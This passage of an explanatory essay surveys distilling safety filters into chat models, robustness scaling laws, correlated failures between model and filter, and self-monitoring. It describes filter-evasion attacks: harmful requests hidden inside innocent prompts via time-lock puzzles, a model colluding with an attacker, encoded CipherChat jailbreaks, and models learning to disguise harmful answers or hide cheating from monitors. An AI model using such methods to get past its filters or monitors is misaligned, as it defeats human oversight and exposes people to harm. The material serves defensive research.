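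Neither team trained its model to reproduce a guard's scores. A developer could try this by training the model so that its probability of producing the refusal token matches the guard's estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. The token's probability would then serve as a built-in filter score with an adjustable threshold, and the developer could measure its calibration against labeled prompts.

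## How large must the student, or the filter, be?

A guard model with 435 million parameters can match an 8-billion-parameter one on standard benchmarks, so a small filter can handle familiar text. Resisting attacks seems to take more capacity than ordinary accuracy does, and a chat model trained to reproduce a filter's judgments must also keep all its other skills. Separate filters are limited too, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models will accept harmful prompts that cannot be detected by any filter that uses much less compute than the model.

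### Why robustness takes more parameters

A straight line that separates two groups of points may fail when an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it, because the line may cut through some of the squares. Keeping every square on the correct side then requires a more crooked boundary, which takes more parameters to describe.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this picture to explain their results on handwritten digits. They started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks gave the same answer for every image when trained on PGD attacks, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks fit the attacked images increasingly well. But even in a large network, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a widened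 ResNet labeled 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had found a similar trend. With adversarial training, larger networks were more robust, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. Without it, robustness peaked at a medium size. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputed that added capacity brings real robustness. Wider networks resisted attacks that follow gradients, apparently because their gradients were smaller, but were more vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack. Defensive distillation had failed for a similar reason. Capacity may therefore be necessary for robustness, but it isn't enough.

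### A law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version of the claim that robustness requires size. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples, each with d dimensions, they showed that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

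Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and ε is how far the model's average squared error falls below that noise. If the inputs have 100 dimensions, the minimum slope the bound requires at a model's steepest point is about 10 times as large with one parameter per example as with 100.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. When the input dimension d is large, a smooth function has almost the same value on nearly all inputs, so the chance that it matches n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

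The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant. Gaussian data and mixtures of such distributions qualify.
- The network's weights aren't astronomically large, and its output changes smoothly as they change.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow.

A developer can avoid the last condition by stopping training early. The theorem also bounds the steepest slope anywhere, and that slope may occur far from any input a user would send.

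Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with the digit experiments of Madry and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The formula suggests 1 to 10 million, if the images have 15 to 150 effective dimensions rather than 784, one per pixel. For ImageNet, it suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative.

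The law's bound still applies when a developer trains a large network and distills it into a small one, and the large network's size can relax the bound only by a logarithmic factor. A good teacher may help a student find a robust solution, but only if the student is large enough to represent it. The bound covers only students that fit noisy labels, so it might not apply to a student that copies a teacher's smoother scores.

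von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended the law to classifiers whose output jumps from one label to another. They replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. A classifier that fits noisy labels again needs about nd parameters to keep this distance large. In their experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, the distance grew with the width of the network. An average can hide a few inputs that lie very close to the boundary, however, and those are the ones an attacker looks for.

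These theorems don't give a minimum size for a language model, because a jailbreak can change the whole prompt. In experiments, the link between size and robustness is weaker for language models than for image models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models without safety training were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. With adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computing power. At the sizes tested, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's computing power without doubling their own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so attacking a large enough model might eventually take more computing power than defending it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that larger ones took more resources to attack but weren't correspondingly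 harder to jailbreak.

### When the teacher is too strong

A small student can also learn less from an excellent teacher than from a mediocre one, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) traces the observation to Cho and Hariharan (2019). A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a remedy called the teacher assistant, a mid-sized model that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student.

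Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the gap in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the student's loss on ordinary text:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and L₀ is the loss it would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments. A better teacher lowers the first term, L_T, but raises the rest of the formula, which is the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's. Beyond some point the gap grows faster than L_T falls, and the student gets worse.

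The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula. Two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one is much larger. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap between teacher and student is in learning ability, which depends on training data as well as size.

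They also found that the KL divergence between student and teacher always rose as the teacher improved. A student can therefore predict text better while matching its teacher less closely, which weakens any safety guarantee based on imitation.

The gap may matter less in practice than these results suggest. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated an earlier comparison in which students learned to reproduce a teacher's reasoning about mathematics. In most cases, distillation made the students worse than before, so the comparison had mostly measured how much it harmed them. The researchers then chose 15 tasks on which the students had more to learn. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, they saw signs of a capacity gap on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation consistently helped. But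 when one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well as the other's or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples.

None of these experiments distilled a filter. A guard's verdict is a much simpler target than a page of text, so the gap is probably smaller when a developer compresses a guard. A student that is a chat model may be larger than the guard, as one of Alfarra and colleagues' Llama students was.

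### Compressing a guard eighteenfold

*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 into DeBERTa, a text classifier with 435 million parameters. Existing collections of harmful prompts aren't very varied, and a small student overfits to them, so the researchers generated more prompts.

The researchers asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model to write a harmful request and began the model's reply with "I have an idea for a prompt:". Gemma completed the request 97% of the time, compared with 13% without those words. The researchers collected 100,000 requests this way. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each one, and the teacher labeled every pair, as well as each request on its own. The student then trained on these examples and on WildGuardMix, an existing labeled dataset. Half of its loss came from matching the teacher's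 output and half from matching the labels.

The table gives F1 scores, with the average across the four benchmarks in the last column.

| Model | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 8 billion parameters | 80.6% | 48.6% | 85.5% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Student, 435 million, no generated prompts | 70.9% | 61.2% | 83.8% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
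| Student, 435 million | 72.4% | 62.8% | 83.3% | 75.8% | 73.6% |
| Student, 184 million | 70.7% | 57.8% | 81.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Student, 71 million | 64.8% | 43.2% | 79.5% | 70.3% | 64.4% |

The best student beat its teacher on average with 0.6% of the arithmetic operations per token. But it lost on two of the four benchmarks, and one of its wins was on WildGuardMix, which it had trained on. The student without generated prompts also beat the teacher on average, so some of the advantage came from the existing labels. The generated prompts helped more with ranking. Adding them raised average precision-recall area, which measures how well a guard's scores separate harmful from harmless text across all thresholds, from 79.6% to 83.6%, compared with 77.2% for the teacher.

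Architecture mattered as much as size. A 494-million-parameter Qwen2 student, built like a chat model, averaged only 69.1% F1. DeBERTa can use the words on both sides of each word, while a chat model can use only the words before it. A chat model may therefore not learn a guard's behavior as easily as a dedicated classifier does.

### Small guards on unfamiliar inputs

Lee and colleagues report that both teacher and student detected several well-known jailbreak methods. Those methods target chat models, so an attack designed to lower the student's score would be a harder test. Both guards failed on CipherChat, which encodes harmful requests and answers as numbers. After further training on only 25 encoded pairs mixed with WildGuardMix, the student detected most of these attacks, while the teacher still performed poorly. A small guard can be easier to repair, although this repair covered only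 one code.

The team also trained a model to write prompts that its 435-million-parameter student would consider likely to draw harmful answers, then had the teacher, Llama Guard 3, judge them. This tests whether the student still agrees with its teacher on inputs optimized against the student. Those prompts scored 0.83 with the student and 0.82 with the teacher. Prompts written to satisfy two older toxicity classifiers scored 0.84 with those classifiers and zero with the teacher. This is good evidence that the student doesn't raise false alarms on strange text. The experiment didn't look for harmful prompts that the student considers safe, which are the errors an attacker wants.

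Small guards also did well on standard tests in later work. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts and trained much smaller students on them. The students matched the teacher on adversarial text to within statistical error, but the teacher did better on clean prompts. One student wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the teacher, a difference of about six prompts out of roughly 600 that could be chance. The study did not cover jailbreak detection, so its "adversarial" text is milder than a determined attack.

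Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a 395-million-parameter classifier that scored 82.9% on a combined F1 measure. Guards with 1 and 3 billion parameters that write out their reasoning scored 82.1% and 82.5%. The classifier also caught far more harmful text when the operator allowed very few false alarms, because the reasoning guard's scores clustered near 0 and 1. Na suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a 304-million-parameter guard that scored 88.0% on WildGuard's own data, compared with 88.9% for the much larger WildGuard.

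Larger guards don't reliably do better on unfamiliar inputs either. In Young's comparison, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma outperformed the 9-billion-parameter version, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one. Young suggests that larger guards may memorize more benchmark-specific patterns. *Guarding the Meaning* found that small guards were inconsistent when text was reworded, in much the same way as large ones, and that extra training helped both.

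Both large and small guards can do badly on unfamiliar formats. *UniGuard* tested guards on ATBench, which contains records of what AI agents did. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 score of 7.3%, and a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters had 9.8%. The larger guard scored much higher than the smaller one on PolicyGuardBench (59.5% against 4.3%) but much lower on DynaBench (13.2% against 56.7%). The guards' training seems to matter more here than their size.

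### One set of weights, many skills

A compressed guard can use all its parameters to detect harm, and it doesn't need to be good at anything else, such as mathematics. When a developer builds a filter into a chat model, the same weights must detect harm, write a good refusal and still do everything else the model could do before. Madry and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that robustness can come at the expense of ordinary accuracy even in a network with a single task, and a chat model has many more tasks that could suffer.

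Alfarra and colleagues' soft prompts add less than 1% to a model's memory use, far too little to hold a copy of the guard. They work by drawing on what the chat model has already learned about harm. That may explain why a small addition can help so much, and why steering vectors, which are even smaller, did worse. It also means that the prompt affects internal activity that the model's other skills depend on.

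*ASGuard* (2025) shows the tradeoff between blocking attacks and answering other requests. On Llama 3.1, a defense called Circuit Breaker cut a jailbreak's success rate to zero, but the model refused so many other requests that its general reliability score fell to 30.6. The paper's own method, which changes how strongly the model uses certain internal components and then fine-tunes it, reduced attack success by 34 points and kept the reliability score at 71.8.

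A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid the competition between safety and skill. When the students of Zhang, Liu and colleagues learned refusals from a safer model, those with 12 and 13 billion parameters became less safe, and the smaller ones lost mathematical ability. A large model may have enough capacity for both safety and skill, but training still has to find weights that provide them.

### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

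A filter usually has far less computing power than the model it protects, because a filter as large as the model would double the computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference. Their main theorem is that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there exist an attacker and a language model such that the attacker's prompts draw harmful answers from the model, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

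The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are calculations that take a set amount of time, however many computers work on them in parallel. A standard example is

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square the number and take the remainder t times in a row. Anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with its remainder after dividing by 6 × 10, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 immediately.

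The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle, takes the shortcut to its solution, and uses the solution to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker has a simple language model write an innocent prompt, but uses those bits in place of the random draws that would normally choose each word. The result might be a question about gardening.
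3. The filter sees a normal question. To find anything wrong with it, the filter would have to solve the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.
4. The protected model works backward from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

Ball and colleagues also prove that stronger filters can fail if the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the attack defeats every filter that runs in polynomial time, which covers essentially all practical computation. This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In another version, the attacker uses the model's public key, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption is secure.

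Their theorem about output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it applies when harm is hard to recognize, as with a business plan whose damage appears only after someone carries it out. In the proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a puzzle hidden inside it that the filter can't solve. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them.

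### Do real filters face this problem?

A practical filter only has to catch attacks that work on the model it protects. The theorem proves that prompt filtering fails for at least one model, which a developer has no reason to build. An ordinary chat model doesn't recover random bits from a question about gardening and then perform a long series of squarings. Even if it did, it would probably give the harmful answer in plain text, where an output filter could read it.

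Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but note that attackers have exploited theoretical weaknesses before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like an artificial edge case. They also cite evidence that some language models behave differently in training and deployment, which makes a model that hides its behavior from a filter less far-fetched.

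CipherChat is a mild version of the same problem, because a chat model may be able to decode a message that its guard can't. An attacker may need only a simple code instead of a time-lock puzzle, but a simple code is also easier to defend against. A developer can train the guard on the code or decode the text before filtering it. The theorem rules out a filter that catches everything, but it doesn't estimate how many realistic attacks a good filter will miss.

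Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. This supports putting some safety inside the model, but it doesn't prove that doing so works. A model that has decrypted a harmful request has the information it needs to refuse, which the filter lacked, but whether it does refuse depends on its training.

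Distilling the filter wouldn't provide that training, because a perfect copy would miss the same hidden requests the filter misses. To do better than the filter, the student would have to learn from plain requests what makes a request harmful, then apply this to a request it had just decoded. Models don't always do this, as the encoded-text attacks on GPT-OSS-20B showed.

A developer can also give the filter access to the model's internal activity, as Anthropic does with its linear probe. Such a probe could in principle detect a harmful request after the model has decoded it, without having to decode it again. The theorem on prompt filters doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a filter that sees only the prompt.

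## What is lost when two layers of defence become one?

A chat model's safety training and its filter each miss some harmful requests. If they miss different ones, few harmful requests get past both. A developer who distills the filter into the model and then removes the filter keeps only one layer. If the filter stays, there are still two layers, but the filter may add less protection than before, because a model trained on a filter's verdicts tends to miss the same requests as the filter.

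### How often both layers miss

Suppose the model fails to refuse a share a of harmful requests, and the filter fails to block a share b. If r is the correlation between their misses, both layers miss a request with probability

ab + r × √(a(1−a) × b(1−b))

The first term, ab, is the probability that both layers miss if they are independent. The second term is r times the product of the two misses' standard deviations, since a yes-or-no event with probability a has a standard deviation of √(a(1−a)). The table applies the formula to two layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests.

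| Correlation | Both layers miss | Filter misses, given that the model has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of requests that get past both layers.

Even if the student is as good as the filter, removing the filter leaves the 5% failure rate in the last row, which is 20 times the rate for two independent layers. A student that perfectly copied the whole filtered system would keep the lower rate, but in all three matched comparisons described earlier, the student failed more often than the system it replaced.

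Two layers' misses can be correlated even if neither layer was trained on the other. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard to recognize, and each layer misses 41% of those and 1% of the rest. Each layer then misses 5% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both layers miss 1.7% of all requests, about seven times the 0.25% you would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates. An attacker who sends only hard-to-recognize requests gets past both layers 17% of the time.

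### Why keeping the filter may help less than hoped

Distillation adds to this correlation. Suppose a model answers 200 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and its filter blocks 190 of those answers and misses 10. The developer distills the filter into the model, using similar requests. Training teaches the model to refuse requests like the 190 but does not teach it to refuse requests like the other 10, because the filter allowed those answers.

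Now suppose the student learns to refuse 180 of the 190. On its own, it answers 20 harmful requests, a tenth as many as before. If the developer keeps the filter running, the filter blocks 10 of those answers and still misses the other 10, so the filtered system is no safer than it was before distillation. A developer who multiplied the student's 2% miss rate by the filter's 5% would expect one harmful answer per 1,000 requests instead of the actual 10.

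In this example, the filter is still worth running because it halves the number of harmful answers, but it used to cut that number by 95%.

The result could also be worse. The filter alone would miss 50 of the 1,000 requests, and the original model refused 40 of those. If training on wrongly approved answers weakened these refusals, more than 10 harmful answers would get through.

However, students don't copy all of their teachers' mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion. Across 15 tasks, the students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. Students trained on the teacher's labels also correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong but that the student could answer correctly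 when trained on true labels. A chat model that is larger than its filter may therefore learn to refuse some of the requests that the filter misses.

The students gained more when their teachers' mistakes differed from their own. A filter that fails on different requests than the chat model does is therefore probably a better teacher, but it is also more valuable as a second layer.

### Programs that failed together

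Software engineers faced a similar problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The method relies on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) studied 27 versions of a program that programmers at two universities had written independently from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but multiple versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were probably difficult for everyone, like the hard requests in the example above.

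Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Their result means that engineers can't calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates, though extra versions may still help. A distilled model and its filter are less separate than these programs were, because the model learned from the filter.

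Developers can measure how correlated the layers' misses are when misses are fairly common. With two layers that each miss 5%, a test of 1,000 harmful requests should produce two or three joint misses if the layers are independent and about 26 if the correlation is 0.5. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. If each layer missed one request in 1,000, independent layers would both miss one in a million. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a developer would need to test about 3 million harmful requests and see no joint misses.

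### Language models make similar mistakes

Choosing a filter from another company may not make its errors independent of the model's either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

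These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer, so they aren't values of r. A filter has only two labels, so two filters that misjudge the same text always choose the same wrong one. For a filter and a chat model, the relevant measure is how often both fail on the same request.

An earlier measure called error consistency, which Goel and colleagues build on, comes closer to this. It is

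(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong, and the expected value assumes independence. If two layers have the same miss rate, error consistency is exactly the r in the formula above.

Goel and colleagues extended the measure to include the probability a model gives each answer, then applied it to 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even though every pair compared came from different developers. If the same is true of safety, improving both the chat model and the filter would lower each one's miss rate but make their misses more correlated. However, the study covered multiple-choice questions and didn't test harmful requests.

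Similar models also judge each other too generously. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same kind of bias, which they explain partly by judges marking a wrong answer as right when they would have given that answer themselves. A guard built from the same model as the chat model could approve harmful answers for a similar reason.

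A test of legal knowledge shows how much shared errors can limit a large group of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In a filtered system, either layer can stop a harmful answer, so the more relevant figure is how often all the models were wrong together, which was on 1.6% of the questions. The best model was wrong 9.5% of the time, so even if the other 14 had each been wrong half the time, independent errors would have made all 15 wrong on only about six questions in a million. Some of the 1.6% may have been faulty questions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

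### Safety methods with shared failures

Safety methods can also fail together because they depend on the same assumptions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, a single method with a 1% failure rate would be safer than all ten together.

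Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven methods for making AI systems safe. Three of the methods, which train a model on human ratings, on an AI system's ratings, or on a weaker model's labels, are easy to add to current training. All three share five weaknesses, such as failing when a model generalizes badly from its safety training or only pretends to be safe. The two methods that use another AI system are also vulnerable if the systems collude.

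Distilling a safety filter into a chat model closely resembles training on AI ratings. If the model has already had ordinary safety training, distillation therefore adds a method with nearly the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their comparison, but they consider it a promising addition because it works so differently from training. Replacing the filter with a model trained to imitate it loses some of that difference.

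Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They identify conditions in which several methods might fail but don't estimate r. Goel and colleagues mention a more concrete case. Researchers had proposed unlearning as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two had similar effects on a model.

### Training against the filter's score

A filter can lose more of its value when a developer uses its score as a reward. In the example with 1,000 requests, training would penalize the 190 harmful answers that the filter catches and reward the 10 that it misses. The model could earn more reward by refusing the 190 requests, but it could also learn to write those answers in a form that the filter misses.

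If the model learned to disguise only 30 of the 190 answers and refused the other 160, 40 harmful answers would get past the filter instead of 10. The filter would block none, down from 190, and the developer might conclude that it was unnecessary.

Ball and Haupt cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who found that a second model can detect cheating in a model's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues also warned that too much training against such a monitor can teach the model to hide its cheating.

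Ordinary imitation carries less of this risk because the model isn't trained to find new answers that score well. A developer who uses reinforcement learning could train with one filter and deploy another. Training would then not directly reward the model for exploiting the second filter's mistakes, although the two filters may share some of them.

### Steering answers away from the threshold

Ball and Haupt's own method, Boundary Guidance, trains a chat model to work with a filter that stays in place. To keep the model's answers from drifting toward the filter's threshold, it rewards those that the filter can classify confidently:

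R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

Here u is a separate model's rating of how useful the answer is, t is the filter's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe, and 0.5 is the threshold. An answer with t = 0.45 would pass the filter but earn only 0.05 from the second term, while one with t = 0.02 would earn 0.48. A clearly harmful answer with t = 0.98 would also earn 0.48, because the filter will almost certainly block it.

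Ball and Haupt justify this with a short theorem. Suppose that as an answer's score rises, showing it becomes less valuable and blocking it becomes more valuable. If the operator has set the threshold where the two values are equal, the system does worst on answers that score at the threshold, and moving an answer's score away from it in either direction can't make the result worse.

Four chat models were trained on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated the filtered systems' responses for helpfulness and harmfulness. The filter was running both before and after training.

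| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, and the one decrease in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant. When Ball and Haupt removed the usefulness rating and trained on the filter's score alone, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest refused almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24.

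The method also needs a reasonably good filter. When the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma was the only source of reward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variation shows the danger of training a model to rely on its filter. When a prompt looked unsafe, Ball and Haupt rewarded the model for writing a more obviously harmful answer, which should have been easier to block. But harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and helpfulness fell for all of them. The models refused less often and wrote more explicit answers, and the filter missed some of them.

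Boundary Guidance reduces errors on borderline answers, but it does nothing about harmful answers that the filter scores as almost certainly safe. Such an answer could score 0.02 and earn nearly the full reward. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training might produce more of these answers. They ran each experiment only once, limited answers to 96 tokens, and didn't test what happens if the operator later changes the filter. They also didn't report how the trained models behave without a filter. Under the original reward, a clearly harmful answer earns as much as a clearly safe one if both are rated equally useful, so removing the filter later could be dangerous.

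### Checks that share the model's weights

Developers distill a filter largely to save computing power, but they can save most of it while keeping a separate check. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built checks from the calculations that a chat model already performs. They decided against building the check into the model's behavior because that could harm the model's other abilities, make later fixes harder and complicate training.

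They trained linear probes on the model's internal activity. A probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1, but averaging the scores over a long prompt could hide a short dangerous passage. The team therefore used a moving average:

new average = 0.5 × current token's score + 0.5 × previous average

The prompt's score is the highest value the moving average reaches. If three tokens in a row score 1 and the other 997 score 0, an ordinary average is 0.003, while the moving average reaches 0.875.

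Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried copying the chat model's last layer and retraining the copy as a classifier. The chat model's own weights stay the same, so the classifier can affect its answers only by blocking them. On prompts about biological weapons, the retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that used about 25% as much computing power as the chat model. The probe added almost no computation and was about as good as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computing power as the chat model.

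The test prompts included 2,500 attacks that people had written against other Claude systems, but none designed to beat these particular checks. The researchers warn that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. The same misleading wording could disrupt both the model's refusal and the probe. Further training of the chat model also changes the activity that the probe reads, so the developer would need to retest the probe and perhaps retrain it, which a separate filter wouldn't require.

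Some evidence suggests that separate layers make different errors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put weaker checks in front of their strongest classifier and sometimes got better results than with that classifier alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. In later work, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined a probe with a separate classifier, and the two also made different mistakes.

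But the way a developer combines two checks matters as much as their independence. In a cascade like the one Anthropic uses, the second check runs only on what the first one flags. The system blocks an exchange only if both checks flag it, so it misses anything that either check misses. If two independent checks each miss 5% of harmful exchanges, the cascade misses 9.75%. Independence reduces false alarms in a cascade, but it increases misses. To limit those misses, a developer can set the first check to flag exchanges very readily, since the second can clear the harmless ones. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the first check still avoids the second.

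### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic has gone further and made the chat model its own monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that follows each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and the reasons for its assessment. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the check requires only a few more tokens.

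With a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* that self-assessment added less than 2% to the cost of running the model. It also reported that the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. When Anthropic removed all fraud examples from the training data, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud cases.

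These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how independent the two layers are. The 78% is a rate of agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both Claude and the classifier missed doesn't lower it. It also includes conversations in which Claude gave no harmful answer. A request that Claude recognized and refused should be easy for it to flag afterward, but a second layer is most useful when the first has failed.

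A test of self-assessment as a live filter comes closer to answering the question. According to 凤凰网, the filter reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, stopping about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If it had stopped 78% of them, the rate would have fallen to about 17%. Constitutional Classifiers had cut the success rate of a different set of attacks from 86% to under 5%. Shared weaknesses may explain part of the poor result, but attackers could also see which requests were blocked and reword them until one worked.

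Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, so that attackers don't learn what it has flagged. Each night, the system groups the flags by organization, and staff review accounts with repeated high-priority flags. An attacker may get one harmful answer, but one who needs hundreds has to avoid detection every time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that the system has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed, which is good evidence that it doesn't make exactly the same errors as those methods. The researchers have also used it to improve their other classifiers. That should reduce misses overall, though it may also make the classifiers' remaining errors more alike.

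A model can catch its own mistakes partly because it reads the completed answer, which didn't exist when it decided whether to refuse. Another reason is that a model may answer a request that it would classify as harmful if asked. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* describes this in leading models as a "lack of metacognitive coherence". Asking the model separately whether a request is harmful can then add protection without teaching it anything new about what is harmful.

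Self-assessment adds less when the model has been convinced that the request is legitimate, because the misleading text is still in the conversation when the assessment begins. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned to write the assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited its blind spots. If Anthropic also used Mythos Preview as a separate monitor, the two checks could miss some of the same conversations.

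A model that deceived its users could also lie in its assessment. A probe might still detect the deception, because it reads the model's internal activity and doesn't depend on an honest answer. But if the developer rewarded the model for a low probe score, training could change that activity, and the probe would have the same problem as any other filter used as a reward.

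## When should safety sit in the model, in a filter, or in both?

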